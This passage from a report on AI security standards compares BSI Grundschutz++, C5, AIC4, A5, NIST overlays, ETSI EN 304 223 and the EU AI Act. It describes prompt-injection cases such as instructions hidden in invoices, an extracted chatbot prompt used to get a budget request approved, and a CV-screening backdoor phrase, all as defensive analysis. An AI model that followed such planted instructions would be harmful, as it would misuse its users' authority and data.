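| Language model | Model theft, data poisoning, invented answers | Servers, outsourcing, data protection |
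| Database | Leaked or altered data, stored prompts | Databases, servers, patches and changes |

Although every part has at least one module, the modules for the language model cover only the server it runs on and the contract with whoever operates it. A company could meet all their requirements and still have a model that invents payment dates. The modules matched to prompt injection require the company to harden its computers, train its staff and secure its web application, but these measures don't stop the assistant from following an instruction hidden in an invoice.

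Hardam evidently does not consider the modules sufficient either, because the talk goes on to a separate risk analysis that uses OWASP's list. Its example is a chatbot that approves budget requests at an invented company. The operator's instructions contain the approval criteria, such as a limit of 50 euros for office supplies and automatic approval for one named employee. The chatbot answers "approved" if a request meets the criteria, and the front end is connected to the accounting system. An employee who extracts the instructions can tailor a request to them, and one who plants an instruction in a request may get it approved even if it does not meet the criteria.

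The access management module would not necessarily prevent this. The login can correctly identify the employee as Alice, but the model receives her name as text along with the request. If Alice writes that she is submitting it for the favoured colleague, the model may act on that claim. The company could avoid the problem by having ordinary software check the name and the amount, and using the model only to read the request.

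Someone has to turn this kind of reasoning into requirements. A company that writes its own module would describe the assistant, list the threats to it and set at least one requirement to counter each threat. The module could include the supplier-list rule for the mail tool and the repeat tests after a model change. A large authority can manage this work, but a small town that chose Grundschutz to avoid risk analysis probably can't.

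### Grundschutz++

The old compendium had problems unrelated to AI. Neweling (2026), in *Deep-Dive ins neue Kompendium*, also a HiSolutions talk, traces logging through it. The main logging module has 11 requirements containing 45 separate demands, and more than 30 other modules add further demands. One demand is mandatory in one module but only recommended in three others. Wording such as "as strict as possible" gives auditors nothing to measure. The compendium does not cover logging for modern cloud software at all.

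The BSI released the catalogue for the successor, Grundschutz++, on 1 January 2026, as Puppe reported on the news site heise online in *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++*. The catalogue consists of data files in OSCAL, a format that the US standards institute NIST developed so that different programs can exchange security requirements. Practices replace the modules, and each practice groups the requirements for one of the organisation's processes, such as procurement, staffing or detection. In *IT-Grundschutz zu Grundschutz++*, Reinhardt (2026) counts 19 practices, based on a discussion paper that the BSI could still change. The detection practice now contains 18 logging requirements, which other practices refer to instead of repeating.

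Neweling shows the raw form of one requirement, DET.3.1, which states that applications should log security-relevant events for at least a certain period. Separate fields hold a permanent identifier, the security level, the estimated effort, the kind of object affected and the document that can serve as proof. The explanatory text also has its own field, so a program can tell it apart from the requirement.

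Each organisation sets its own log retention period. If the company chooses 30 days, a program can read its servers' settings and flag any that delete their logs after 20. The company might want a longer period for the assistant, to trace an instruction planted in its memory weeks earlier. But the program can check only how long the logs are kept, so a person has to judge whether they contain enough of the assistant's context to reveal the planted instruction.

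Grundschutz++ also leaves more to the organisation. The old compendium had mandatory technical requirements, whereas in Neweling's account the mandatory ones now concern the management system, for example a uniform method for assessing risks. Most of the rest are recommendations, but according to Reinhardt, an organisation that does not meet a requirement still has to consider the resulting risk and have its management approve the deviation. This brings Grundschutz closer to ISO/IEC 27001. This flexibility suits AI systems because they vary so much, but it also means that users have to do some of the work that Grundschutz was supposed to spare them.

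Neweling and Reinhardt mention no AI-specific requirements in the new catalogue, although their overview could easily have omitted one. Users of AI systems should therefore expect to add their own requirements.

Users of Grundschutz++ may not notice that they need to add requirements for an AI assistant. They assign each asset to a category, and the asset inherits that category's requirements. An assistant can always go under "applications". Reinhardt describes a separate risk review as necessary for processes with high protection needs, so an assistant in an ordinary process could get a full list of requirements without anyone having thought about prompt injection. Oppelt's BSI slide deck, *Grundschutz++*, includes a step for adding requirements, but whoever carries it out has to know what is missing.

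### Blueprints, and a method still in progress

A blueprint is a ready-made selection from the catalogue for a certain kind of organisation, process or system. Its author chooses the relevant practices, sets parameters such as a minimum password length of 14 characters, and adds requirements that the catalogue lacks. *Blaupausen im Grundschutz++* (Weiß, 2026) cites a requirement that users narrow down the catalogue using suitable blueprints. A good blueprint for AI assistants would therefore reach many organisations that would never look for AI guidance.

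The BSI has not announced a blueprint for AI. Weiß lists planned blueprints for the federal administration, for regulated sectors and for cases where the BSI itself checks compliance, as well as one that defines the standard level of security. But the BSI intends to approve blueprints written by the community, so others could write one for AI. A blueprint can import requirements from several catalogues, so an author could combine the BSI's logging requirements with AI requirements from another organisation, provided these are available in OSCAL. As of February 2026, the BSI still had to decide how binding blueprints would be, whether organisations could be certified against them, and who would maintain them.

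The BSI published a first guide to the method for applying Grundschutz++ in March 2026, for pilot projects only. Under Oppelt's timetable, the BSI was to start the pilot in April and publish the final method in October at it-sa, a security trade fair. It is unclear whether it met the October date. According to Puppe in *Grundschutz++: BSI names date for certification from 2027*, the guide was still the March version and "very incomplete" shortly before training on the new standard was due to start on 1 November. Certification is nevertheless due to begin on 1 January 2027.

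Organisations that use the old compendium can wait before switching, but the sources disagree on how long. Puppe reports that the old version remains valid until the end of 2028. Reinhardt gives the end of 2029 as the last date to register for certification, and Oppelt expects certification to remain possible until October 2031. These dates may refer to different stages of the same transition. Oppelt's date is five years after publication of the new method, so it would move if publication were delayed.

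### Can versioned requirements keep pace with AI?

Data files make it much easier to distribute changes. The BSI keeps the catalogue in a version control system that shows exactly what changed between two releases, so security officers no longer have to read each new edition in full to find the changes. Blueprints can benefit too, because they refer to the catalogue instead of copying it. ISO's cloud guidance had no such link and fell years behind.

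But someone still has to decide what the new requirement should be, and the BSI has been slow to do this for AI. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* explains that AIC4, its 2021 criteria for AI cloud services, has not been updated because international work on test criteria and methods is "still ongoing and highly dynamic". An authority can reasonably want to avoid a German standard that conflicts with an international one a year later, but waiting leaves the criteria unchanged while the field moves quickly.

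ATLAS can change every month because it imposes no requirements, whereas a new Grundschutz requirement may cost thousands of organisations money. If the BSI added one on agent memory in March and replaced it in June, some organisations would have only just finished implementing the first version. Auditors also need a fixed version to audit against. Numbered releases provide one, but Puppe notes that the BSI has not yet explained exactly what audits will be based on.

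Machine-readable requirements will therefore help most where the BSI is confident of the content and only details change, such as a retention period or a list of permitted encryption methods. The agency has also started to use this approach for AI. According to heise online's *Data quality*, it published a draft on training data quality with 143 metrics and methods, and put it online in two machine-readable repositories. A developer can calculate how well a dataset represents each group of people, but there is no comparable calculation for whether an assistant will follow instructions in a stranger's invoice.

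### What auditors examine under C5, AIC4 and A5

Grundschutz is for organisations that secure their own IT. The company that uses the assistant also depends on a cloud provider and a model provider, and can't inspect either. The BSI addresses this problem with C5, a catalogue of minimum requirements for cloud services that it first published in 2016.

A C5 audit produces a report rather than a certificate. The provider describes its service and controls, and an independent auditor tests them against the criteria. The auditor writes the report under ISAE 3000, which BDO's *ISAE 3000* describes as the overarching standard for audits of matters other than financial reporting. Customers use the report in their own risk analysis, and customers who read it learn more than they would from a certificate. The BSI writes the criteria but has no part in choosing auditors and does not review their reports.

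The BSI published the current version, C5:2026, on 7 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* highlights the addition of quantum-resistant encryption and more precise requirements for containers. Providers must also disclose which country's law applies to them and their parent companies. According to KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services*, the new version is binding for audit periods starting from 1 June 2027, so customers will still receive reports under the 2020 version for some time.

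AIC4 builds on C5 and adds criteria for services that use machine learning. These cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and, only where it affects security, bias. A customer normally needs both reports, because an AIC4 report alone does not show whether the provider's ordinary security is sound, and a C5 report need not cover the model's weaknesses.

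The technology it covers is dated. The BSI names deep neural networks alongside random forests and boosting, two methods that combine many simple decision rules and are common in fraud filters. It mentions language processing as an application but did not focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The BSI planned to address this in a revision, which it has since put on hold. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models, including those that act as agents.

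A5, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, is meant to cover much more than AIC4. The BSI published a draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until 31 August. The German security consultancy usd writes in *A5* (2026) that it is for everyone involved in developing, operating or overseeing AI systems. It could therefore also apply to a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, which AIC4 does not cover. The first criteria form a baseline module that isn't tied to any particular technology or application. The audit follows C5's approach and again uses ISAE 3000.

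| | C5 | AIC4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 2016, revised in 2026 | Published in 2021, no longer updated | Draft of July 2026 |
| What the auditor examines | General security of a cloud service | How the provider develops, tests and runs machine learning in the service | Trustworthiness of an AI system, in the cloud or elsewhere |
| Who relies on the report | Cloud customers | Customers who use AI from the cloud | Probably customers, managers and regulators |
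| What it builds on | Existing security standards | C5, as a prerequisite | C5's audit method |

usd describes A5 as the first set of criteria for the trustworthiness of AI systems. It is the first for AI systems in general, but AIC4 did much the same for cloud services five years earlier. usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* also describes the catalogues the BSI has published for generative AI in public administration and for AI in finance. A5 could bring these catalogues together.

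It could also fill the gap that ISO/IEC 42006 leaves for audits of individual AI systems. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* points out that ISO/IEC 42006 is also not yet aligned with ISAE 3000. A buyer of the company assistant would learn more from a report on that assistant than from a certificate for its supplier's management system.

### One criterion from wording to evidence

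C5 criterion OIS-06 requires a cloud provider to manage risks systematically. AIC4 criterion SR-02 presupposes this and also requires the provider to consider attacks specific to AI, in which the BSI explicitly includes attacks that extract data from a model. Suppose the company's model provider has trained a model on customer letters and commissions an audit of it. The invented details below show what evidence an auditor could ask for.

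The auditor starts with the provider's risk register, which should have an entry for data extraction. The provider might have written there that an outsider could use repeated queries to get the model to reproduce names and account numbers from the letters. The provider has named a person responsible for the risk, rated it as high, and chosen to remove account numbers before training and run an extraction test before each release. The auditor has to judge whether these measures suit the risk. Removing account numbers does not protect the names, for example, so the test has to cover them.

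The auditor then checks whether the provider does what the register describes. The provider released four versions of the model during the audit period, so the auditor asks for four test records. Three are in order. The provider has no record for the fourth version, which it released in a hurry in May, and admits that it skipped the test. The auditor reports this as a deviation. The company can now find out whether its assistant used the May version and what letters went into the training data.

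An SR-02 audit can uncover such a lapse without establishing how resistant the model is, because the three recorded tests may have been weak. Compact argues that auditors can run adversarial tests themselves, so this auditor could try to extract letters from the current version. The result would then depend on the auditor's skill and time, as with the invoice tests under OWASP's AISVS. The BSI calls the extent to which auditors can examine robustness an open question, and therefore wants the report to describe the robustness the service offers and its limits.

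Explainability works similarly. The provider analyses whether users need explanations of the model's output and takes measures if they do. Since the provider makes most of these decisions, the BSI requires the report to document the need, the measures and their limitations. Customers must then decide whether this is enough for their purpose, and according to the BSI they bear any remaining risk.

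SR-02 is worded openly enough to cover newer attacks. The BSI wrote it in 2021, before most companies had heard of prompt injection, but an auditor can now treat prompt injection as an AI-specific attack. A fixed list from that year would probably have left it out. But the open wording also means that a poorly informed auditor may still accept a risk register that omits prompt injection.

### Does a fixed baseline suit AI?

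A baseline works when many organisations run similar systems and face similar threats. Thousands of German offices have Windows computers, so the BSI can analyse the risks once for all of them. The risks of AI systems depend more on how each one is used. Two town halls may use the same language model, one to summarise its own council minutes and the other to read letters from the public and enter data in the residents' register. The second is far more exposed, because strangers can feed text to the model and the model can change records. A module called "language models" would therefore contain too many requirements for the first town hall or too few for the second.

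The BSI could deal with some of this variety by classifying AI systems by what they read and what they can do. A blueprint for assistants that read only internal documents and have no tools could be short. One for assistants that read outside mail and act on it would need approval steps, restricted tools and repeated tests. The classification would still apply after a change of model, since it depends on how the organisation connects the model to its other systems. A5's baseline module, by contrast, applies to every technology and use. Its criteria have to make sense for both a fraud filter and a chatbot, so they will probably concern procedures more than specific defences.

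Some requirements are already stable enough for a baseline. Kühn's (2025) slides on the BSI's international work, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, summarise joint design principles for language model systems based on zero trust, under which no component is trusted by default. The principles warn against blind trust in a model's output and advise against fully autonomous operation without human oversight. An organisation can follow this advice whichever model it uses. Requirements on the model's own resistance to attack are not stable yet because there is no agreed way to measure it.

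The best argument for a baseline is that organisations would often do nothing without one. BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026) rates the security situation as tense to critical, partly because of developments in AI, and finds that many organisations neglect basic measures. Reinhardt cites a survey in which 57 percent of municipalities regarded cyber attacks as a serious threat but only 35 percent had an up-to-date security plan. A municipality without a current plan for its ordinary computers is unlikely to produce a good risk analysis for an AI agent, but it might follow ten clear requirements.

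Only 152 institutions held a Grundschutz certificate in February 2026, though many more use the method without one. Federal authorities have had to apply the method since 2017, yet Reinhardt quotes a description of their progress in 2025 as "shattering". More requirements will not help organisations that fail to implement the existing ones, so an AI blueprint would have to be short.

A BSI blueprint for AI assistants would also have to come soon. *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026), from Germany's informatics society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, calls for dependable ways to test AI in response to recent security incidents. The BSI could publish a provisional version now, limited to permissions, approvals, logs and supplier contracts, and review it every six months. Requirements for the model's own resistance to attack could wait until there is an agreed way to test it. The blueprint should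 also require a risk analysis for any assistant that reads text from outsiders and can act on it, even where the organisation rates its protection needs as normal.

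## NIST overlays, the ETSI baseline and European law

The BSI's blueprints select requirements from a catalogue, set values and add what the catalogue lacks. NIST, the US standards institute, calls a very similar document an overlay and has been preparing several for AI since 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, wrote a new baseline for AI instead. Both are voluntary. Some standards have legal effect in the EU, but the one intended to have it for AI security is still unfinished.

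### How an overlay changes a control

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. It has more than a thousand entries, counting the "enhancements" that make a control stricter or more specific. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. An agency rates a system as low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm a security failure would cause, and then starts from the matching baseline, a preselected subset of the controls. An overlay adjusts this subset for one kind of system. It can add controls, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, reword a requirement or explain how it applies.

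NIST (2026) showed what this could look like for AI in an annotated outline for a January workshop. The outline covers predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, and has two use cases. In one, a model reads sensor data from machines, predicts failures and creates work orders for repairs. In the other, a model scans job applicants' CVs, predicts who will do well and does the first round of screening. In both cases, the organisation later updates the model with the actual outcomes.

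In the catalogue, one of the controls, RA-05 (Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning), requires an organisation to scan its systems for known vulnerabilities, analyse the results, fix the real problems within a set time and share what it learns so that others can fix similar systems. The catalogue leaves the scanning frequency blank for the organisation to fill in, for example with "monthly". For both use cases, the overlay suggests scanning when the system goes into operation, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on the organisation's own risk assessment. It also explains what the scans should cover, such as machine learning libraries that change often and the model's files.

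For the CV screener, the second of these occasions matters most. If the company retrains the model after each hiring round, a monthly schedule could leave the new version unscanned for weeks. The last part still leaves the interval open, and the outline suggests no value for the repair deadline, which is also blank in the control. A conventional scanner is also of limited use here because it compares installed software with lists of known flaws. It can detect an outdated library, but not that the model favours any CV containing a certain hidden phrase.

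NIST works through eleven controls and enhancements in this way. It adds explanation to all eleven and fills in a blank in one, but does not change the wording of any requirement. Six of the eleven are additions to the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes the organisation has already implemented. So far, NIST approaches the security of predictive AI mostly by choosing more controls from the existing catalogue and explaining how they apply, much as Bezombes and colleagues recommended to ENISA. However, the eleven are only examples. NIST lists 48 more candidates, from input validation to automatic voltage controls, and asks reviewers whether the catalogue needs entirely new controls.

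Some of the explanation does not apply to language models. For the control on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST advises organisations to check incoming data for system commands, much as they would for SQL injection. This is feasible for the maintenance model, which receives numbers from sensors, but the company assistant receives prose, in which an attacker's instruction can look like any other sentence.

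The overlays for the assistant are due in a later volume. NIST plans a general introduction and four volumes of overlays, for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. It originally hoped to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and then moved the date to between April and June 2026. As of 20 October 2026, its project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the January outline. In January, NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. The project's new name has no technical meaning. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that an executive order in September directed agencies to replace "AI" with "SI".

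### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is less detailed than SP 800-53. It lists 106 outcomes, such as authenticating users, services and hardware, but leaves open how to achieve them. A "profile" ranks these outcomes for a particular sector or technology. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) is a draft profile for AI. It ranks the outcomes separately for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI. Priority 1 outcomes are the most urgent. Priority 3 outcomes are "foundational", and organisations should still address them.

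Outcome PR.AA-05, for example, requires an organisation to define and review access permissions and grant nobody more access than their work requires. The draft gives this outcome priority 1 for securing AI systems, because they can interact in unpredictable ways and may need their own access policies. It also gets priority 1 for withstanding attackers who use AI, where the advice is to maintain ordinary access controls well. For defensive AI it gets priority 2, with a reminder to review the agents' privileges periodically. A manager at the company could use the row to decide that the assistant's permissions come before other work, but an engineer would need SP 800-53 or an overlay to work out what to do.

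Megas and colleagues went through a complete framework outcome by outcome and wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where they found nothing special about AI. This makes the draft an unusually direct guide to what carries over. For example, controlling physical access to equipment carries over unchanged for securing AI systems. But the phrase can mislead if read alone. The draft also applies it to the outcome on tying identities to credentials, while another column of the same row recommends cryptographic signing for AI agents, because the agents may have access to data and tools that their users don't.

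The Profile calls the ranking "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expertise. Unlike OWASP's 2026 list, the ranking is not based on incident data, and a company may have good reasons to rank the outcomes differently. The Profile is still a preliminary draft. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

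### EN 304 223 and its British origin

ETSI was faster because it started from a finished text. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which it wanted to turn into an international standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names this code and a set of guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies as the two foundations of ETSI's work. ETSI first issued a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. It then turned this into a full European standard, EN 304 223.

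ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives 8 December 2025 as the date of adoption. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any of their own that conflicted with it. The document is free and only 16 pages long. Its principles follow the life of an AI system:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Staff know the threats; security counts as much as performance; someone assesses the risks; people remain responsible |
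| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure and the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test |
| Deployment | Inform end users and others affected |
| Maintenance | Provide updates and patches; monitor behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly |

Many security checklists neglect the last phase. A company that replaces its CV screener may leave the old model on a server, where an attacker could still use it to find out about past applicants.

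ETSI indicates who is mainly responsible for each principle, using roles that come from the British code. Developers create or adapt a model or AI system, and system operators run one in their own infrastructure. Data custodians control access to the data that a system needs and look after the integrity of that data. One organisation can have several roles, so the company would also become a developer if it fine-tuned the assistant's model.

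| Role | In the example of the company assistant | Some of the duties in the British code |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model provider and the firm that built the application | Test security before release; supply security updates; treat a major update as a new version |
| System operator | The company | Test before putting the system into use; log what it and its users do; prepare to restore it after an attack |
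| Data custodian | Whoever manages the document store | Check that the planned use suits the sensitivity of the data; help keep an inventory; take part in disposal |

This division helps settle which party should have prevented a loss. The data custodian is the most useful addition because it is clearly responsible for protecting a stored contract from tampering. Under the ISO standards, the AI team and the security team could each leave that task to the other.

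The duty to retest after an update is similar to one in NIST's overlay for RA-05. Under the British code, a developer who makes a major update has to repeat the security tests, as for a new model. The developer should also help operators prepare, for example by letting them try the new version early. The overlay has nearly the same trigger, a significant change to the model, but the duty falls on the organisation that runs the system. The company running the assistant therefore has to scan it after a change that the provider may not have announced. ETSI places the duty on the provider, which knows about the change but can't test the company's mail tool or document store. The company therefore needs both the provider's tests and its own scans, along with the notice clause in its supplier contract.

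Both versions also leave "major" undefined. A provider that adjusts its model slightly every week could argue that no single update is major, even if the model behaves quite differently after six months. The company could avoid this argument by rerunning a fixed set of malicious invoices every week, whether or not the provider has announced a change.

ETSI has written a companion specification for assessing conformity, TS 104 216, and a guide with examples. An assessor can easily check whether an operator keeps logs or a custodian has an inventory. Checking whether a system withstands adversarial attacks, which the British code also requires, is as hard as under OWASP's AISVS.

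### How standards gain legal force in Europe

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree throughout their life, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data and model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The Article does not mention prompt injection, but the general duty should cover it, because an instruction hidden in a document is an outsider's attempt to alter the output.

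NIST's CV screener is high-risk under the Act, which lists recruitment among the sensitive uses of AI. NIST's other use case, the maintenance model, usually isn't high-risk unless it is a safety component of something like a power grid. The company assistant wouldn't normally be high-risk either, although it can send mail and read payment records. The Act classifies systems mainly by their possible effects on people's safety and rights, so a system that is attractive to attackers can fall outside Article 15.

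"Appropriate" is too vague for an engineer to build to, and the EU leaves the detail to harmonised standards. To create one, the European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard that covers particular legal requirements. Experts draft it, and national bodies comment and vote. The Commission then checks it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that meets the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume its system fulfils the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary.

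Using the standard is voluntary. The maker of the CV screener could choose its own measures and explain in its technical documentation why they satisfy Article 15. It would then bear more of the legal uncertainty, so most companies prefer a harmonised standard when one exists. If the standard covers poisoning but not some newer attack, the presumption does not extend to the newer attack, and the maker still has to show that it has dealt with it.

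EN 304 223 is a European standard but offers no such presumption. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. A supplier can use the standard to show good practice, and a buyer can write it into a contract, but neither can rely on it for Article 15. CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards organisations, are still preparing a standard for that purpose, the draft prEN 18282.

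prEN 18282 is harder to draft than the ETSI standard was. Many requirements in the documents discussed so far let the organisation choose the decisive value, such as the failure rate it accepts or the interval between scans. If prEN 18282 did the same, a company could obtain a legal presumption of conformity by setting itself easy targets. But a fixed limit, say one successful attack in a thousand, would mean little without rules on who attacks, for how long and with what knowledge of the defences. The likely compromise is to prescribe the testing process in detail and leave the thresholds to a documented risk assessment.

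The lack of finished standards was a main reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems used in the listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers that regularly retrain or replace their models may not keep this exemption for long.

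One security duty in the Act already applies. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have had to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The company assistant may well run on such a model. The duty makes the model's parameters harder to steal, but it doesn't require the provider to make the assistant safe to connect to a mailbox.

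### An audit of three AI frameworks

Companies also use documents written for other purposes as security guides. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan and co-authors audited three such documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a risk toolkit from the British data protection authority, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers went through the documents line by line and noted every "security concern", defined as a recommendation that could compromise security if followed as written. They discarded concerns they couldn't agree on, and four industry experts checked the rest.

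The audit found 136 concerns. By the researchers' measure, NIST's framework left 69.23 percent of the identified risks unaddressed, and the British toolkit left 80 percent of its high-risk concerns unresolved. ALTAI had the highest score for exposure to attack, 0.51. The researchers blamed incompletely defined processes in the documents and a lack of guidance on implementation.

The researchers calculated these percentages from the number of concerns they had found themselves, not the number of risks that AI systems face. NIST's figure therefore doesn't mean that the framework misses two thirds of all AI security risks. The decimals don't indicate precision either, since a count as small as 9 concerns out of 13 would give 69.23 percent.

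The severity of the concerns also depends on judgement. The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then derived a risk score from the two, which in this method is usually their product. A vague sentence about data access might be "occasional" (3) and "moderate" (2), which gives 6. Someone slightly more pessimistic would rate it one step higher on each scale, as "likely" (4) and "critical" (3), which doubles the score to 12. The complete loss of a system also scores only four times as high on the severity scale as a minor impairment.

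The researchers measured how consistently they coded the three documents. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement beyond chance, was between 0.84 and 0.90, which is high, but it covered only whether a passage raised a concern. They settled disagreements in the later coding, which included probability and severity, by discussion. The high alpha is therefore weak evidence that another team would arrive at similar scores.

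One of their measures is the share of total risk from each kind of cause. Under-defined processes accounted for 0.33 of the risk in ALTAI, and insufficient guidance accounted for 0.25 in the other two documents. The researchers sorted causes into four categories, so an even split would give each 0.25. ALTAI's figure therefore suggests a weak point, but the figure for the other two documents hardly stands out.

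It is also unclear whether AI frameworks are worse than others. The audit builds on a method that Stevens and co-authors had used on three established digital compliance standards. They found 148 issues in those, so more than a hundred problems across three such documents may be normal.

The most reliable finding is therefore the qualitative one that all three documents are about governance, and that someone who relies on them for security will find many passages too vague to implement. Madhavan and colleagues don't claim that the documents fail at their original purpose. Since the study ended in May 2024, other documents have supplied some of the missing detail. EN 304 223 assigns duties to named roles, AISVS has requirements that a tester can check, and ISO/IEC 27090 describes attacks and countermeasures. NIST is also revising the AI RMF. Auditing the newer documents with the same method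 would show whether they have fewer undefined processes, though RA-05's open scanning interval suggests that they still have some.

### Many frameworks and the tables between them

As more frameworks appear, their requirements increasingly overlap. The company that runs the assistant might need an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for one customer, conformity with EN 304 223 for another and a CSF profile for its American parent, while its developers work with OWASP's lists. Under all four, the company should limit the assistant's permissions. It has to do this only once, but it may have to describe and prove it four times in different words, which leaves its security staff less time to test the assistant.

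A crosswalk is a table that shows which entries in one framework correspond to entries in another. The Cyber AI Profile in effect contains one. Its row on access permissions refers to twelve controls in SP 800-53, to several countermeasures in ATLAS, and to OWASP's AI Exchange and its LLM list, which has its own mapping appendix. With such a table, the company can collect evidence once, such as the assistant's list of permissions and the result of a test, and file it under each framework. It can also look for gaps by investigating any risk on OWASP's list that has no match among its controls.

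But a match means only that two entries are related. The Profile's row on access permissions lists twelve SP 800-53 controls, including one on wireless access. Suppose another table links an ETSI provision on the assistant's permissions to the same row. Software that followed both links would wrongly match the ETSI provision to the control on wireless access. Entries on the same subject can also differ in how binding they are, since EN 304 223 has requirements where the Profile offers only considerations.

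Crosswalks also become outdated when the lists they cite change. The December 2025 draft of the Profile refers in many rows to "LLM03 Supply Chain" on OWASP's list, even in the row on access permissions, where Excessive Agency would be the obvious match. OWASP renumbered its list in August 2026, and LLM03 is now Excessive Agency, so that row happens to have the right number with the wrong name. In the row on understanding the organisation's mission, neither the number nor the name fits well.

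The amount of upkeep depends on how people organise the tables. Comparing each of eight frameworks directly with every other takes 28 tables, and a new edition of one framework makes seven of them out of date. If one of the eight serves as a common reference, seven tables are enough, and a new edition of any of the others affects only one. This is less accurate, because the others are then compared through a third document that may divide the subject differently. The CSF suits this role because its outcomes are general, but they are too general to distinguish between two detailed requirements on, say, approving an agent's tool calls.

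A crosswalk cannot supply a test that the frameworks themselves lack. If five frameworks require an organisation to evaluate its model's resistance to attack but none defines a passing result, a table linking them shows only that they cover the same subject. A crosswalk also cannot transfer legal force from one standard to another, so EN 304 223 would not gain a presumption of conformity even if it matched the future harmonised standard perfectly.

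EU lawmakers have created such an equivalence in one case. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to software. A high-risk AI system covered by that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if its maker shows that it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements.

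## Access rights, isolation, supply chain checks and logging for AI systems

Most of the documents described so far call for limited access rights, isolation of risky software, checks on bought-in components and logging. Security teams used all four controls long before language models existed. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint advice on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies recommend securing agents within existing security frameworks, but warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

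### Access rights and the confused deputy

Access control relies on administrators knowing what a program has to do and for whom. They give the program an account with only the rights it needs (the principle of least privilege), and the system checks requests against those rights.

This assumption caused trouble long before AI. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

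A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Hardy's compiler had the user's authority to write debugging output and its own authority to write statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which one it meant to use. The company added a command for switching between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file without already having it.

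The company assistant can become a confused deputy too. It acts for the clerk, but its mail account lets it send messages to anyone, and text in an invoice can influence which address it uses. The compiler's programmer knew which line of code wrote the statistics, but a model composes a tool call from its whole context, so nobody can reliably tell whether an address came from the clerk or the invoice. Asking the model whose authority it is using doesn't help, because a hidden instruction could determine the answer.

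The software around the model therefore has to keep the two apart. For example, the mail tool could accept only a reference to a supplier the clerk has selected, not an address. Such a reference is close to what Hardy calls a capability. The model would still write the message, but it couldn't choose the recipient.

### Why rights fixed at login are a poor fit

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, with keys that no other agent uses. The organisation keeps a register of approved agents and refuses any key that isn't in it. Credentials expire when the job is done. A central service checks identity and rights at every call, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at start-up.

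Access rights assigned at login suit a clerk for the whole working day because the clerk's duties change slowly, but an AI assistant's task changes with each sentence the clerk types. "Have we paid the printing firm?" requires reading one supplier's payments, and "tell them when we will" requires sending one email. An assistant with rights broad enough for everything the clerk might ask has far more access than either task needs.

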